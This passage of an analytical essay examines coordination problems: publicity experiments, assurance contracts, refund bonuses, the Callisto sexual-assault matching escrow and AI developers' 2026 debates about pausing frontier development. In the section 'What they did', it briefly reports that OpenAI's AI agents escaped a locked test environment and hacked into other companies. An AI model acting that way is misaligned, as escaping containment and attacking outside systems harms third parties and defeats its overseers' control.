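This fits the idea that voters needed to know what other voters had learned. But a course that reaches more villages also informs more people directly, and people who expected their neighbours to change their votes may already have differed from the others. The evidence from Mali therefore supports the idea that publicity matters, but doesn't measure how much it adds.

The same course also widened the gap between men and women in civic life. Gottlieb found that it drew attention to existing norms against women participating in public affairs. Women learned from the course, but those who took part reported more penalties from men in their households and from male leaders in their villages. This resembles the fear of scorn in Kyrgyzstan, though the evidence comes from interviews rather than a comparison of public and private lessons.

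Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues argued in *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (2019), a study in Benin, that news about a politician's performance changes votes only if voters care about it and believe that others do too. EGAP's *Can Common Knowledge Improve Common Goods?* describes their experiment, which was designed to compare private and public screenings of the same information. They expected the public screenings to have more effect. An earlier report on the experiment, *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium*, found that voters rewarded a good performer only when the news both reached many people and came with an explanation of why performance mattered. Otherwise, good news reduced the incumbent's vote.

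### Does publicity strengthen any message?

The most likely interpretation of these experiments is that publicity strengthens whatever message it carries, including messages the organisers did not intend. In Kyrgyzstan, it made discouraging news more discouraging. In Mexico, it spread both the view that violence is wrong and the impression that violence is widespread.

This is a reasonable working assumption, but it is not yet established. The most direct evidence on social norms comes from Kyrgyzstan, where the researchers randomly chose which women heard that their neighbours knew. The main comparison there is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers found no benefit from publicising good news. The evidence that publicity helps a welcome message comes mainly from one Mexican village, where hills separated the public audience from the private one. In the laboratory, a loudspeaker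 made bakers much more willing to cooperate, but students in Rome did no better with public advice than with private.

For social norms, a better test would randomly assign whole villages to hear the same accurate local figure, either privately or at a public meeting. Esenaliev and colleagues recommend assigning villages instead of individuals so that neighbours do not receive contradictory news, and they suggest that public meetings could create common knowledge. Until someone runs such a test, organisers have good reason to find out what people privately think before announcing it. If 92% of a village supports women in politics, a public meeting may help villagers discover this, but a campaign that announces how few people support them may give opponents the confidence to speak up.

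## Pledges that take effect only if enough people sign

A woman who learns that most of her neighbours agree with her still takes a risk if she acts before they do. She can avoid that risk by signing an assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only if a stated number of people sign.

### How the pledge changes the decision

Suppose Ann and Ben can each sign a pledge to join that takes effect only if both sign. Ann then gets 5 if Ben signs and 3 if he does not. She also gets 3 by refusing, so signing can't leave her worse off. If *p* is the probability that Ben signs, signing is worth

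5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*.

Without the pledge, Ann needed *p* to be at least 0.6. With it, any chance that Ben will sign is enough, or a probability above 0.05 if the effort of signing lowers her payoff by 0.1. Her doubt about whether Ben trusted her had reduced her estimate to 0.45, which kept her at home before but is more than enough for her to sign. Ben's threshold for signing is just as low, which gives Ann more reason to expect that he will.

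The bad outcome is still possible with the pledge. If each is certain that the other won't sign, neither has a reason to sign. The signers also have to learn whether the pledge has taken effect. An organiser who tells them one by one over an unreliable channel could bring back the generals' problem, so a public announcement is safer.

### When people who don't sign also benefit

Ann gets nothing from Ben's effort unless she joins. The pledge works less well when the benefit reaches everyone, including people who don't join. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) shows this with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The table gives one resident's payoff under three arrangements.

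| Arrangement | Resident's choice | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | Help | −100 | 900 |
| | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign | Help | 0 | 900 |
| | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | Help | 0 | 900 |
| | Stay home | 0 | 0 |

Without a pledge, a resident may stay home because he doubts the others will help or because he hopes to free ride on them.

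The mayor's promise to start only if enough people sign removes the risk of wasted effort, but a selfish resident still does better by leaving the digging to others. If the mayor requires everyone to sign, nobody can free ride, because the digging won't start and the town will flood if anyone refuses. But the town will also flood if one resident misunderstands the offer and doesn't sign. And if people have to walk to the town hall to sign, anyone who expects someone else to refuse will stay home.

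### Paying signers when the target is missed

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract. Someone who wants to provide the public good, whom he calls the entrepreneur, promises to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people do. Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives the example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Each signer pays $80 if all ten sign, and receives a bonus of, say, $5 if fewer do.

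| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | $100 − $80 = $20 | $5 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so a person's beliefs about the others no longer matter. If all ten see this, they all sign and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. He could charge almost $100 each and keep nearly $200, though Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards $80.

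The example depends on the entrepreneur knowing what the good is worth to each person. If it is worth only $70 to one of the ten, that person will refuse when he expects the rest to sign, and the entrepreneur will owe the other nine $45. A lower target would protect the entrepreneur against a few such people, but it would also let people free ride again.

A bonus can still help in that case. Suppose the ten-person action that needs six people is worth 5 to signers and 6 to everyone else if it succeeds, and 3 to everyone if it fails. A person gains 2 by signing if exactly five of the other nine sign, and loses 1 if more than five do. The expected gain and loss are equal when each person signs with a probability of about 0.605, and the group then reaches its target about 65% of the time. It is also stable for nobody to sign. Giving each signer a bonus of 1 when the target is missed raises the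 probability of signing to about 0.65 and the group's success rate to about 75%. It is then no longer stable for nobody to sign, because anyone who expected no other signers would sign to collect the bonus.

Tabarrok also studied large groups in which each person's value for the good is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to sign, and it fails half the time. The entrepreneur profits when exactly the required number sign, because each signer has to pay to get the good only in those cases. His expected profit is the value of the good to the signer who values it least, times the number of signers required, times the probability that exactly the required number sign.

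For 100 people, the entrepreneur's profit is about 0.5 × 50 × 0.08 = 2, from a good worth about 50 to the group. For 10,000 people, it is about 0.5 × 5,000 × 0.008 = 20, from a good worth about 5,000. Profit grows only with the square root of the group's size, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok describes, because an exact hit becomes less likely as the group grows. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts cannot raise much money unless the entrepreneur can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

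### Experiments with refund bonuses

The economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in the laboratory and found that people responded broadly as the theory predicts (*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, 2017). Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas then used a set-up closer to a real fundraising website (*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, 2021). Students in groups of ten each learned privately what a project was worth to them, from 20 to 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to raise 300, and everyone could see every contribution on screen. If the group missed the target, contributors got their money back, in some cases with a bonus.

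| Bonus if the target was missed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% of 170 | 86 |
| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% of 220 | 29 |
| 20% of contributions in the first minute | 67.0% of 230 | 50 |

Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so ideally all of them would have succeeded. With refunds alone, fewer than half did. Without a bonus, projects that started slowly usually failed. In those failures, about 22% of students gave nothing, compared with 8% when there was a bonus. Cason and colleagues think students read a slow start as a sign of free-riding and stopped contributing.

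When the bonus covered the full two minutes, many students waited until the last seconds, and some groups narrowly missed the target. Limiting the bonus to the first minute led students to contribute sooner. On average, groups had raised 234 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 under the other two arrangements. The earlier limit also reduced the cost of a failed project from about 54 to about 40. The difference in success between the two bonuses could be due to chance.

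In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* reported an experiment by the same three economists on the holdout problem. This problem arises when a buyer needs several owners to sell, but an owner who refuses may earn more than those who accept. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for willing sellers had raised sales by 35%, and the buyer reached the target nearly twice as often.

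These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from the bonus's inventor and his coauthors, and the students had no reason to doubt that the experimenters would pay. Real donors would have to trust the entrepreneur. The bonus itself may help earn that trust. In a later working paper, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that offering a bonus is a sign of a project's quality, because an entrepreneur with a strong project is less likely to have to pay it.

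Groups don't always need more assurance. In an experiment reported in *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025), almost all groups reached their target, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. But contributions in that game earned something even when the group fell short, so contributing was less risky.

### Information escrows

Refunds protect people who risk losing money. Someone who accuses a powerful colleague risks her reputation and her job, and a refund cannot restore those once her name is public. She needs her accusation to stay secret until others have made the same one.

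In *Information Escrows*, the lawyers Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that a victim of harassment could give her allegation to a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only after receiving a set number of allegations against the same person. If the number is two, she knows the authorities will never see her allegation alone. They cite a survey in which only 7% of students who had experienced harassment on campus had told a school employee.

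The secrecy also makes the allegations more credible. After a public accusation, investigators have to consider whether later accusers are copying the first. An accuser who uses the escrow does not know whether anyone has filed an allegation before her. If two accusers describe the same unusual behaviour without having coordinated their accounts, the similarity is strong evidence that both are telling the truth.

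An escrow could also reduce the number of complaints that reach anyone, because some allegations that are never matched might otherwise have become ordinary complaints. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want users to keep the right to complain alone at any time. They expect escrows to be most useful where truthful reports are rare and the wrongdoer probably has more than one victim.

### Callisto

Callisto, an American non-profit founded by Jess Ladd in 2011, built such an escrow for reports of sexual assault at universities. In its original version, students could save a private record with the date and time, send it to their university, or enter it in a matching system so that the university would learn of it only if another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students entered 30.1% of completed records in the matching system, more than twice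 the 13.7% they sent to their university.

Callisto later stopped relying on universities. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), many universities put their reputation ahead of helping survivors, and Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, called schools "part of the problem". Since October 2023, anyone in the United States with an active university email address has been able to open an account. A user enters the state where the incident happened, her contact details and a unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. A name would be less reliable because two people can share one.

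The system encrypts each entry. Rajan, Qin and colleagues explain in *Callisto* (2018) that only a lawyer called a Legal Options Counselor can decrypt it, and only after another user has named the same person. The counselor checks the entries and contacts each survivor separately, and the survivors don't meet unless both agree. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that the check is necessary because assailants often enter their own social media handles, and an automatic introduction would put them in touch with their victims.

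Published figures on matches are hard to compare.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Callisto, since 2015 | Records in the escrow that matched | 10% |
| Callisto, 2017–18 | Records in the escrow that matched | 15% |
| *How Callisto Platform Supports Sexual Assault Survivors on College Campuses*, early pilots | Repeat offenders found per user | 1 in 37 |

One offender for every 37 users means that at least two in 37 users, or about 5%, were matched. Callisto's annual report gives figures of 10% and 15%, but not the number of matches.

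The chance of a match depends heavily on how many other survivors use the system. Callisto cites a 2002 study that found repeat offenders commit 90% of campus assaults and harm about six people each. If that is right, and each of an offender's six victims has a 5% chance of making an entry, a victim who makes one has a 23% chance of a match. If each has only a 1% chance of making an entry, the chance of a match falls to 5%. In 2017–18, the share of undergraduates who visited their university's Callisto site ranged from 1.5% to 35%.

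Callisto also reports that survivors who visited its site were six times as likely to report their assault as survivors who didn't visit. But people who were already thinking of reporting had more reason to visit, so the site may not have caused the difference.

One matched user described her experience in a donation appeal on Callisto's blog, when the organisation expected to close for lack of money. She had thought she would report her former partner at once if she knew he had harmed anyone else. She found a match within months of making an entry, and later learned of several other students. "We each wanted to report, but couldn't do it alone," she wrote. Learning that the others existed was enough for her, even though an entry, unlike a signature on an assurance contract, doesn't commit a survivor to anything.

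### Which groups a secret pledge can help

An open letter on a controversial subject has a similar problem, because signing is safer when many others sign. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) proposes that an administrator keep the signatures secret, publish them all together if the target number is reached, and destroy them otherwise. A survey could show how many people agree, but it would not protect the first person to say so under her own name.

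Cashman uses a model to compare this contract with speaking openly. Some people, whom he calls the vanguard, will take part either way. Each of the others gains a benefit *e* from being named on the statement, and the harm from being named shrinks as more people are named.

In one of his examples, the vanguard is 20% of the population, and the harm from being named is 1 minus the share of people named. The harm is 0.8 if only the vanguard is named and zero if everyone is. As in a global game, the person who is just willing to join thinks any share of the people outside the vanguard, from none to all, is equally likely to join. Her average harm from speaking openly is therefore 0.40, so *e* has to be at least 0.40.

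Now suppose that the contract publishes the names only if 70% of the population sign, and that signing costs 0.06 in time and trouble. The chance of publication is 0.375, and the average cost of being named is then 0.15. She signs if

0.375(*e* − 0.15) − 0.06 ≥ 0,

which means that *e* has to be at least 0.31. The contract therefore makes the difference for groups whose members have a benefit between 0.31 and 0.40. Above that range they would speak openly anyway, and below it they stay silent under either arrangement. If signing cost more than about 0.094, the contract would have no advantage.

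The contract is also useless if the vanguard is already large enough to meet the target, or if opponents punish each signer just as harshly no matter how many people sign. Without a credible vanguard, it may never get started. In a large population, one more signature almost never determines whether the names are published, so a person who expects no one else to sign won't bother.

The gain can be small even when all the conditions hold. In another of Cashman's examples, a number from 0 to 1 describes how favourable conditions are. People speak openly when it is above 0.643 and sign the contract when it is above 0.618. By then, the vanguard alone is about 47% of the population. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on real signers. The model also assumes that higher participation always encourages people, which was not true of the students in Hong Kong.

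Cashman also considers two kinds of sabotage. An opponent could set up a fake contract to collect names and leak them, so people need at least some trust in the administrator before they sign. Opponents could also sign a genuine contract and disown the statement as soon as it appears, leaving the sincere signers exposed. If 200 names are enough for safety and up to a tenth of the signers might recant, the target should be 223.

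### Signing and then acting

When Cashman's contract succeeds, the signers have nothing left to do, because publishing their names is the action. Crowdfunding is similar, since the website already has the donors' payment details. Other pledges require people to do something difficult later.

In an extreme case, the Free State Project began asking American libertarians in 2001 to promise to move to a single small state within five years of the 20,000th signature, so that together they could influence its politics. Participants chose New Hampshire in a 2003 vote. The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, but five years later most of the signers still lived elsewhere.

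Once the project met its target, signers no longer had to fear moving alone, but they still had to find jobs and sell their houses. Some had signed more than a decade earlier, and nobody could force them to move. Around 2,000 people had moved before the project reached its target, so they evidently did not need the assurance that others would join them. The signature count was a poor measure of how many people would move, though the campaign to collect signatures may have helped the early movers find one another.

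### Design choices

Anyone who designs a conditional pledge has to make several choices, each of which guards against one failure and can cause another.

| Choice | Failure it guards against | Risk it brings |
|---|---|---|
| A high target | Acting with too few people to succeed or be safe | The group never reaches it |
| A deadline | Holding people to promises they made in different circumstances | Everyone waits until the last moment |
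| A visible count | Willing people assuming that nobody else will sign | A slow start puts people off |
| Anonymity until the target is met | Punishment of early signers | Nobody can see who has signed, so well-known names attract no one |
| Verification | Fake signatures, infiltrators and accused people searching for their accusers | The extra effort and loss of privacy deter real signers |
| Enforcement | People signing and then doing nothing | Fewer people dare to sign |

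The right target depends on why people hold back. If they fear punishment, Cashman proposes the smallest number of signatures that makes signers safe, because a higher target would sometimes keep the names secret when publishing them would have been safe. If they are tempted to free ride, the target should be close to the number of people likely to sign, so that each signature has a good chance of deciding whether the pledge takes effect.

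Whether to show names and numbers depends on how signing makes a person look. Benjamin Franklin, whom Cason and colleagues quote, advised fundraisers to ask the surest donors first and then show the list to the doubtful. That works for a cause that makes its donors look good. For people who risk their jobs by signing, even publishing the count can be dangerous, because if the pledge fails, their opponents learn how few they are. Cashman's ideal contract therefore keeps the failed attempt secret as well as the names, though an organiser who needs hundreds of signatures will find it hard to ask for them without others hearing about it.

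## AI developers, 2026: slowing down if the others do

In June 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer that makes the Claude models, made a conditional promise but did not offer its rivals an agreement to sign. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Its research institute wrote that Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals with the most capable models verifiably did the same. Over the next six months, the heads of rival companies also endorsed a slower pace, but the companies did not agree on a limit.

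### What they said

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates Anthropic's statement to 4 June. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead quotes it at length in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026). Anthropic thought that if one company stopped alone, it would only change which company was ahead. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

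In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signers wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but signing did not commit them to slow down or take any other action.

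Of the 20 signatories at the top of the list, eight work at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at the start-up Thinking Machines. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. None of the 20 works for a Chinese developer or for Elon Musk's AI company. These are prominent people, so their employers are a poor guide to where the other signatories work.

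John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably did, because an OpenAI researcher who saw the list of signatories learned that senior people at rival companies shared her concern and could see her colleagues' names too. But the list also publicized the signatories' belief that no company could slow down alone, so a reader could reasonably conclude that no company was about to go first.

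In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the quiet weeks of August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed 90 minutes later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. All three replied in public, so each knew that the others would see his reply. However, none of them specified how slow progress should be, for how long or under what conditions.

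*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

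Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules.

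### What they did

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reports that, according to Altman, this accident forced the company to pause its model training for a time that summer. In September he also put off selling shares to the public until after that year, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

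Anthropic announced the most definite steps on 30 November. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). No security incident had forced the delay.

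Anthropic also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

| Company | Step | Length | Condition on rivals |
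|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training after its agents escaped | A temporary pause | None |
| Anthropic | Began working with embedded evaluators | Ongoing | None |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | None |
| Anthropic | Promised to wait before using a new model for research on better ones | 14 days per model | None |

Both companies were therefore willing to lose some time without any assurance about what the others would do. None of these steps shows whether Anthropic would keep its June promise about what it would do after its rivals had verifiably stopped.

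People dispute how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the other measure in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026). He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for each model. Anthropic seems willing to wait longer if its rivals have to wait too, which is how a company in an assurance game would behave. A company that only wanted to slow its rivals down would ask for the same law, but it would have less reason to slow itself down first.

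Parekh notes that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a short delay is commercially ruinous.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI 2026), as a starting point for shared safety standards. In it, OpenAI favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week later, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed on measuring AI progress but not on the limit. Without an agreed limit, neither company can say in advance what should make both stop.

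### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game just as well. A company that is sure its rivals have slowed down will do the same in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two equal developers each think the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if either carries on and 4% if both stop. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, so a 10% risk has an expected value of −10. A developer that carries on alone gains a commercial advantage worth 5, and the one that stopped loses 5.

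| | Rival stops | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | −4 | −15 |
| **Carry on** | −5 | −10 |

This is an assurance game. A developer that is sure its rival has stopped prefers −4 to −5, and so it stops. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is the better choice when

−4*p* − 15(1 − *p*) ≥ −5*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is at least 5/6. Being 80% sure of the rival isn't enough.

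If the advantage of carrying on alone is worth *a* instead of 5, the required probability that the rival will stop becomes *a*/6. With an advantage of 3, an even chance is enough. With an advantage of 7, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a company would carry on even if it were certain that the rival would stop. Two companies can therefore agree that a joint pause would be best for both but differ in how much assurance they need, because one has more to gain from a lead or takes the danger less seriously.

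The example also assumes that one developer carrying on is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that each developer that stopped lowered the risk by 3 points, from 10% to 7% and then to 4%. A developer that stopped would gain 3 points in safety but give up 5 commercially, so it would carry on whatever it believed about its rival. Anthropic's view that a lone pause would achieve little is therefore important to the assurance reading. If one company's pause made everyone noticeably safer, the others would be tempted to free ride on it.

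Doubt about a developer outside the agreement can also turn an assurance game between the two inside it into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a third developer will not stop, so a pause by the first two lowers the risk only to 8%. Each of the two would then give up an advantage of 5 to reduce the risk by 2 points, so each keeps developing even if it fully trusts the other to pause.

These numbers are invented, and no company has published its own. Anthropic said directly in June what it would do if the others stopped, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not do so in their September endorsements. In July, Altman described slowing down as "in everyone's interest". That is true of a joint pause in both games, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

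Even Anthropic's answer has become less clear. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. A pause that everyone joined would remove the first reason but leave the other two. In December he said that the United States should pause only if China does too. He put the chances of that at "very low" but said "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

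Anthropic is most plausibly in an assurance game about slowing down, but may not be in one about stopping. There is less evidence about the other companies. Developers also have a large financial incentive not to slow down. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI, and the only developer to keep training could hope for a large share of the rewards.

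### What a company might doubt

Companies that favour a slowdown face three separate obstacles to bringing one about, and evidence that removes one obstacle may not affect the other two.

A company may doubt that its rivals are willing to slow down. Public declarations help less with this doubt than they did for citizens who only needed to know one another's opinions. Morris and Shin found that the citizens comparing estimates of their government have reason to be honest only if they don't gain when the other acts and they stay out. An AI developer does gain when its rivals stop and it continues, so it would call for a slowdown whether or not it meant to join one.

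The investor and former Trump official David Sacks made this point on the evening of 12 September. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise people would know they were just seeking rules that suited them. The companies may have a commercial motive. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn 2026) reports critics' argument that a slowdown among the largest developers could secure their position just as smaller ones are trying to catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than any statement, because the company lost time by it.

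A company that trusts its rivals' intentions may still be unable to tell whether they have stopped, because training happens inside data centres and research happens on staff computers. This was why Anthropic made its June promise conditional on verification. If each company knows that the others cannot check either, it also has to ask whether a rival that sincerely wanted to stop would do so while doubting everybody else. Similarly, Ann stayed at home because she doubted that Ben trusted her.

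American companies doubt both that China would agree to slow down and that its compliance could be verified. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* complains that opponents of a mutual pause keep arguing against a unilateral one, in which China would race ahead. The better objections are that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because any more would let the Chinese projects pull ahead. On this view, the size of the lead limits how long a pause among American companies could last, however much they trust each other. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar debate in China.

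The remaining obstacle is antitrust law, which applies even to companies that trust each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like one of these, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

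Courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers who had argued that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

Competition law makes an assurance problem especially hard to solve. A company may lawfully decide to stop on its own, which it is afraid to do. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would reassure it that the others will stop too, but Felstead points out that they are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

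### A walkout pledge for researchers

Under a proposal posted online in May 2026, AI researchers would act without their employers. Each would pledge to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months, but only if enough peers across the leading companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but only work on safety. The suggested list of employers includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as the main American companies.

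The pledge is an assurance contract, so a signer would not risk walking out alone. A website would show how many people at each organisation had signed, under labels such as "Org. A", without naming the people or the organisations. Signers could see when the pledge was close to taking effect and prepare for it.

If the agreement did take effect, signers could still lose their jobs. A researcher in the United States on a work visa would then have about 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor her. Researchers in China might face worse than unemployment. The organisers would also have to confirm that signers worked where they claimed, and the proposal's author knew of no way to verify a work email address without some risk of exposing its owner.

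A commenter objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and that companies whose staff stayed at work could catch up within months. The author replied that the companies still needed their researchers but that this might not last. A walkout would slow AI development less as AI does more of the work, and according to Axios, Anthropic said in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code.

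The proposal begins with a survey asking researchers under what conditions they would act. It would be worth asking them to guess their colleagues' answers too, as Bursztyn et al. did with Saudi husbands, because a survey can't detect pluralistic ignorance otherwise. In a 2023 survey, 73% of AI researchers reported substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons and about AI helping authoritarian rulers control people. Those answers don't show whether researchers underestimate how many others share the worry or would walk out over it.

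*Pacing the Frontier* only partly fills this gap. It gives a minimum number of employees who want the tools for a slowdown, but those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never heard of it. Employees who want the tools may also be far from ready to stop work.

### Verification backed by governments

Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to checking any promise about pace. They would work inside a company, much as bank supervisors do, and could see how it trains models as well as the finished product. Rivals can rely on this only if the evaluators are free to report what they find and every company lets them in.

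Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme, described by Felstead, to connect such checks to a pause. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. This would settle in advance what starts and ends a pause, so no company would have to guess whether a rival's delay was meant as a signal.

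A contract binding the companies to this would raise antitrust problems. It would be easier to defend if each company signed separately with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's products. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying the law. The statute would also do much of what an assurance contract does, since it would bind every American developer at once. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. In the meantime, the antitrust authorities could issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would tolerate.

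A law would not bind China, and American inspectors have no access to Chinese data centres. A law could also favour the largest companies, as Allyn's critics fear, if smaller ones found the requirements harder to meet. The September accord avoided the difficulties of legislation because it is voluntary, but it therefore gives a company that doubts its rivals little more to rely on than before.

### A unilateral pause that ends if nobody follows

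In the autumn, writers on AI safety argued about whether a careful company should stop even without assurance that others would. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed this in *Against SURA*. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that worried companies must stop, worried employees must quit and worried countries must restrict AI, whatever their competitors do. He wrote that it has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz 2026).

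Alexander supports a joint pause. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranked a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen. The world would then depend on the more careful companies having enough of a lead to spend time on safety before the others catch up. If those companies stop and their worried staff resign, the race continues under people who care less.

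The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agreed in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by an AI company. He argued that delays and monitoring cost money and that only a company with a lead can afford them.

Alexander's critics attacked the fallback plan. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, thought it was effectively the same as openly racing for national dominance, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad ones. Felstead had noticed a similar pattern among the companies. Each may think it is more careful than the rest and conclude that it should keep going, and if they all follow Alexander's advice on that basis, nobody slows down. Mowshowitz accepted that a global pause is unlikely and that someone should prepare for its failure, but he still expected moderate forms of stopping and speaking out to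 help on balance, even if the race continued.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied on 3 November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a version in which a company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if others don't pause in response. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects and adapt the definition as others join. This is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone at the start.

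The two-developer example shows the advantage of this plan. Suppose a short pause that nobody follows lowers the company's payoff by 1, and that the rival will not stop unless the company goes first. If the rival follows with probability *p*, trying is worth −4*p* − 11(1 − *p*), compared with −10 if both carry on. The company should therefore try if *p* is at least 1/7, or about 14%, whereas committing to stop required 83%. The rival's decision is also easier, because it can see that the first company has already stopped.

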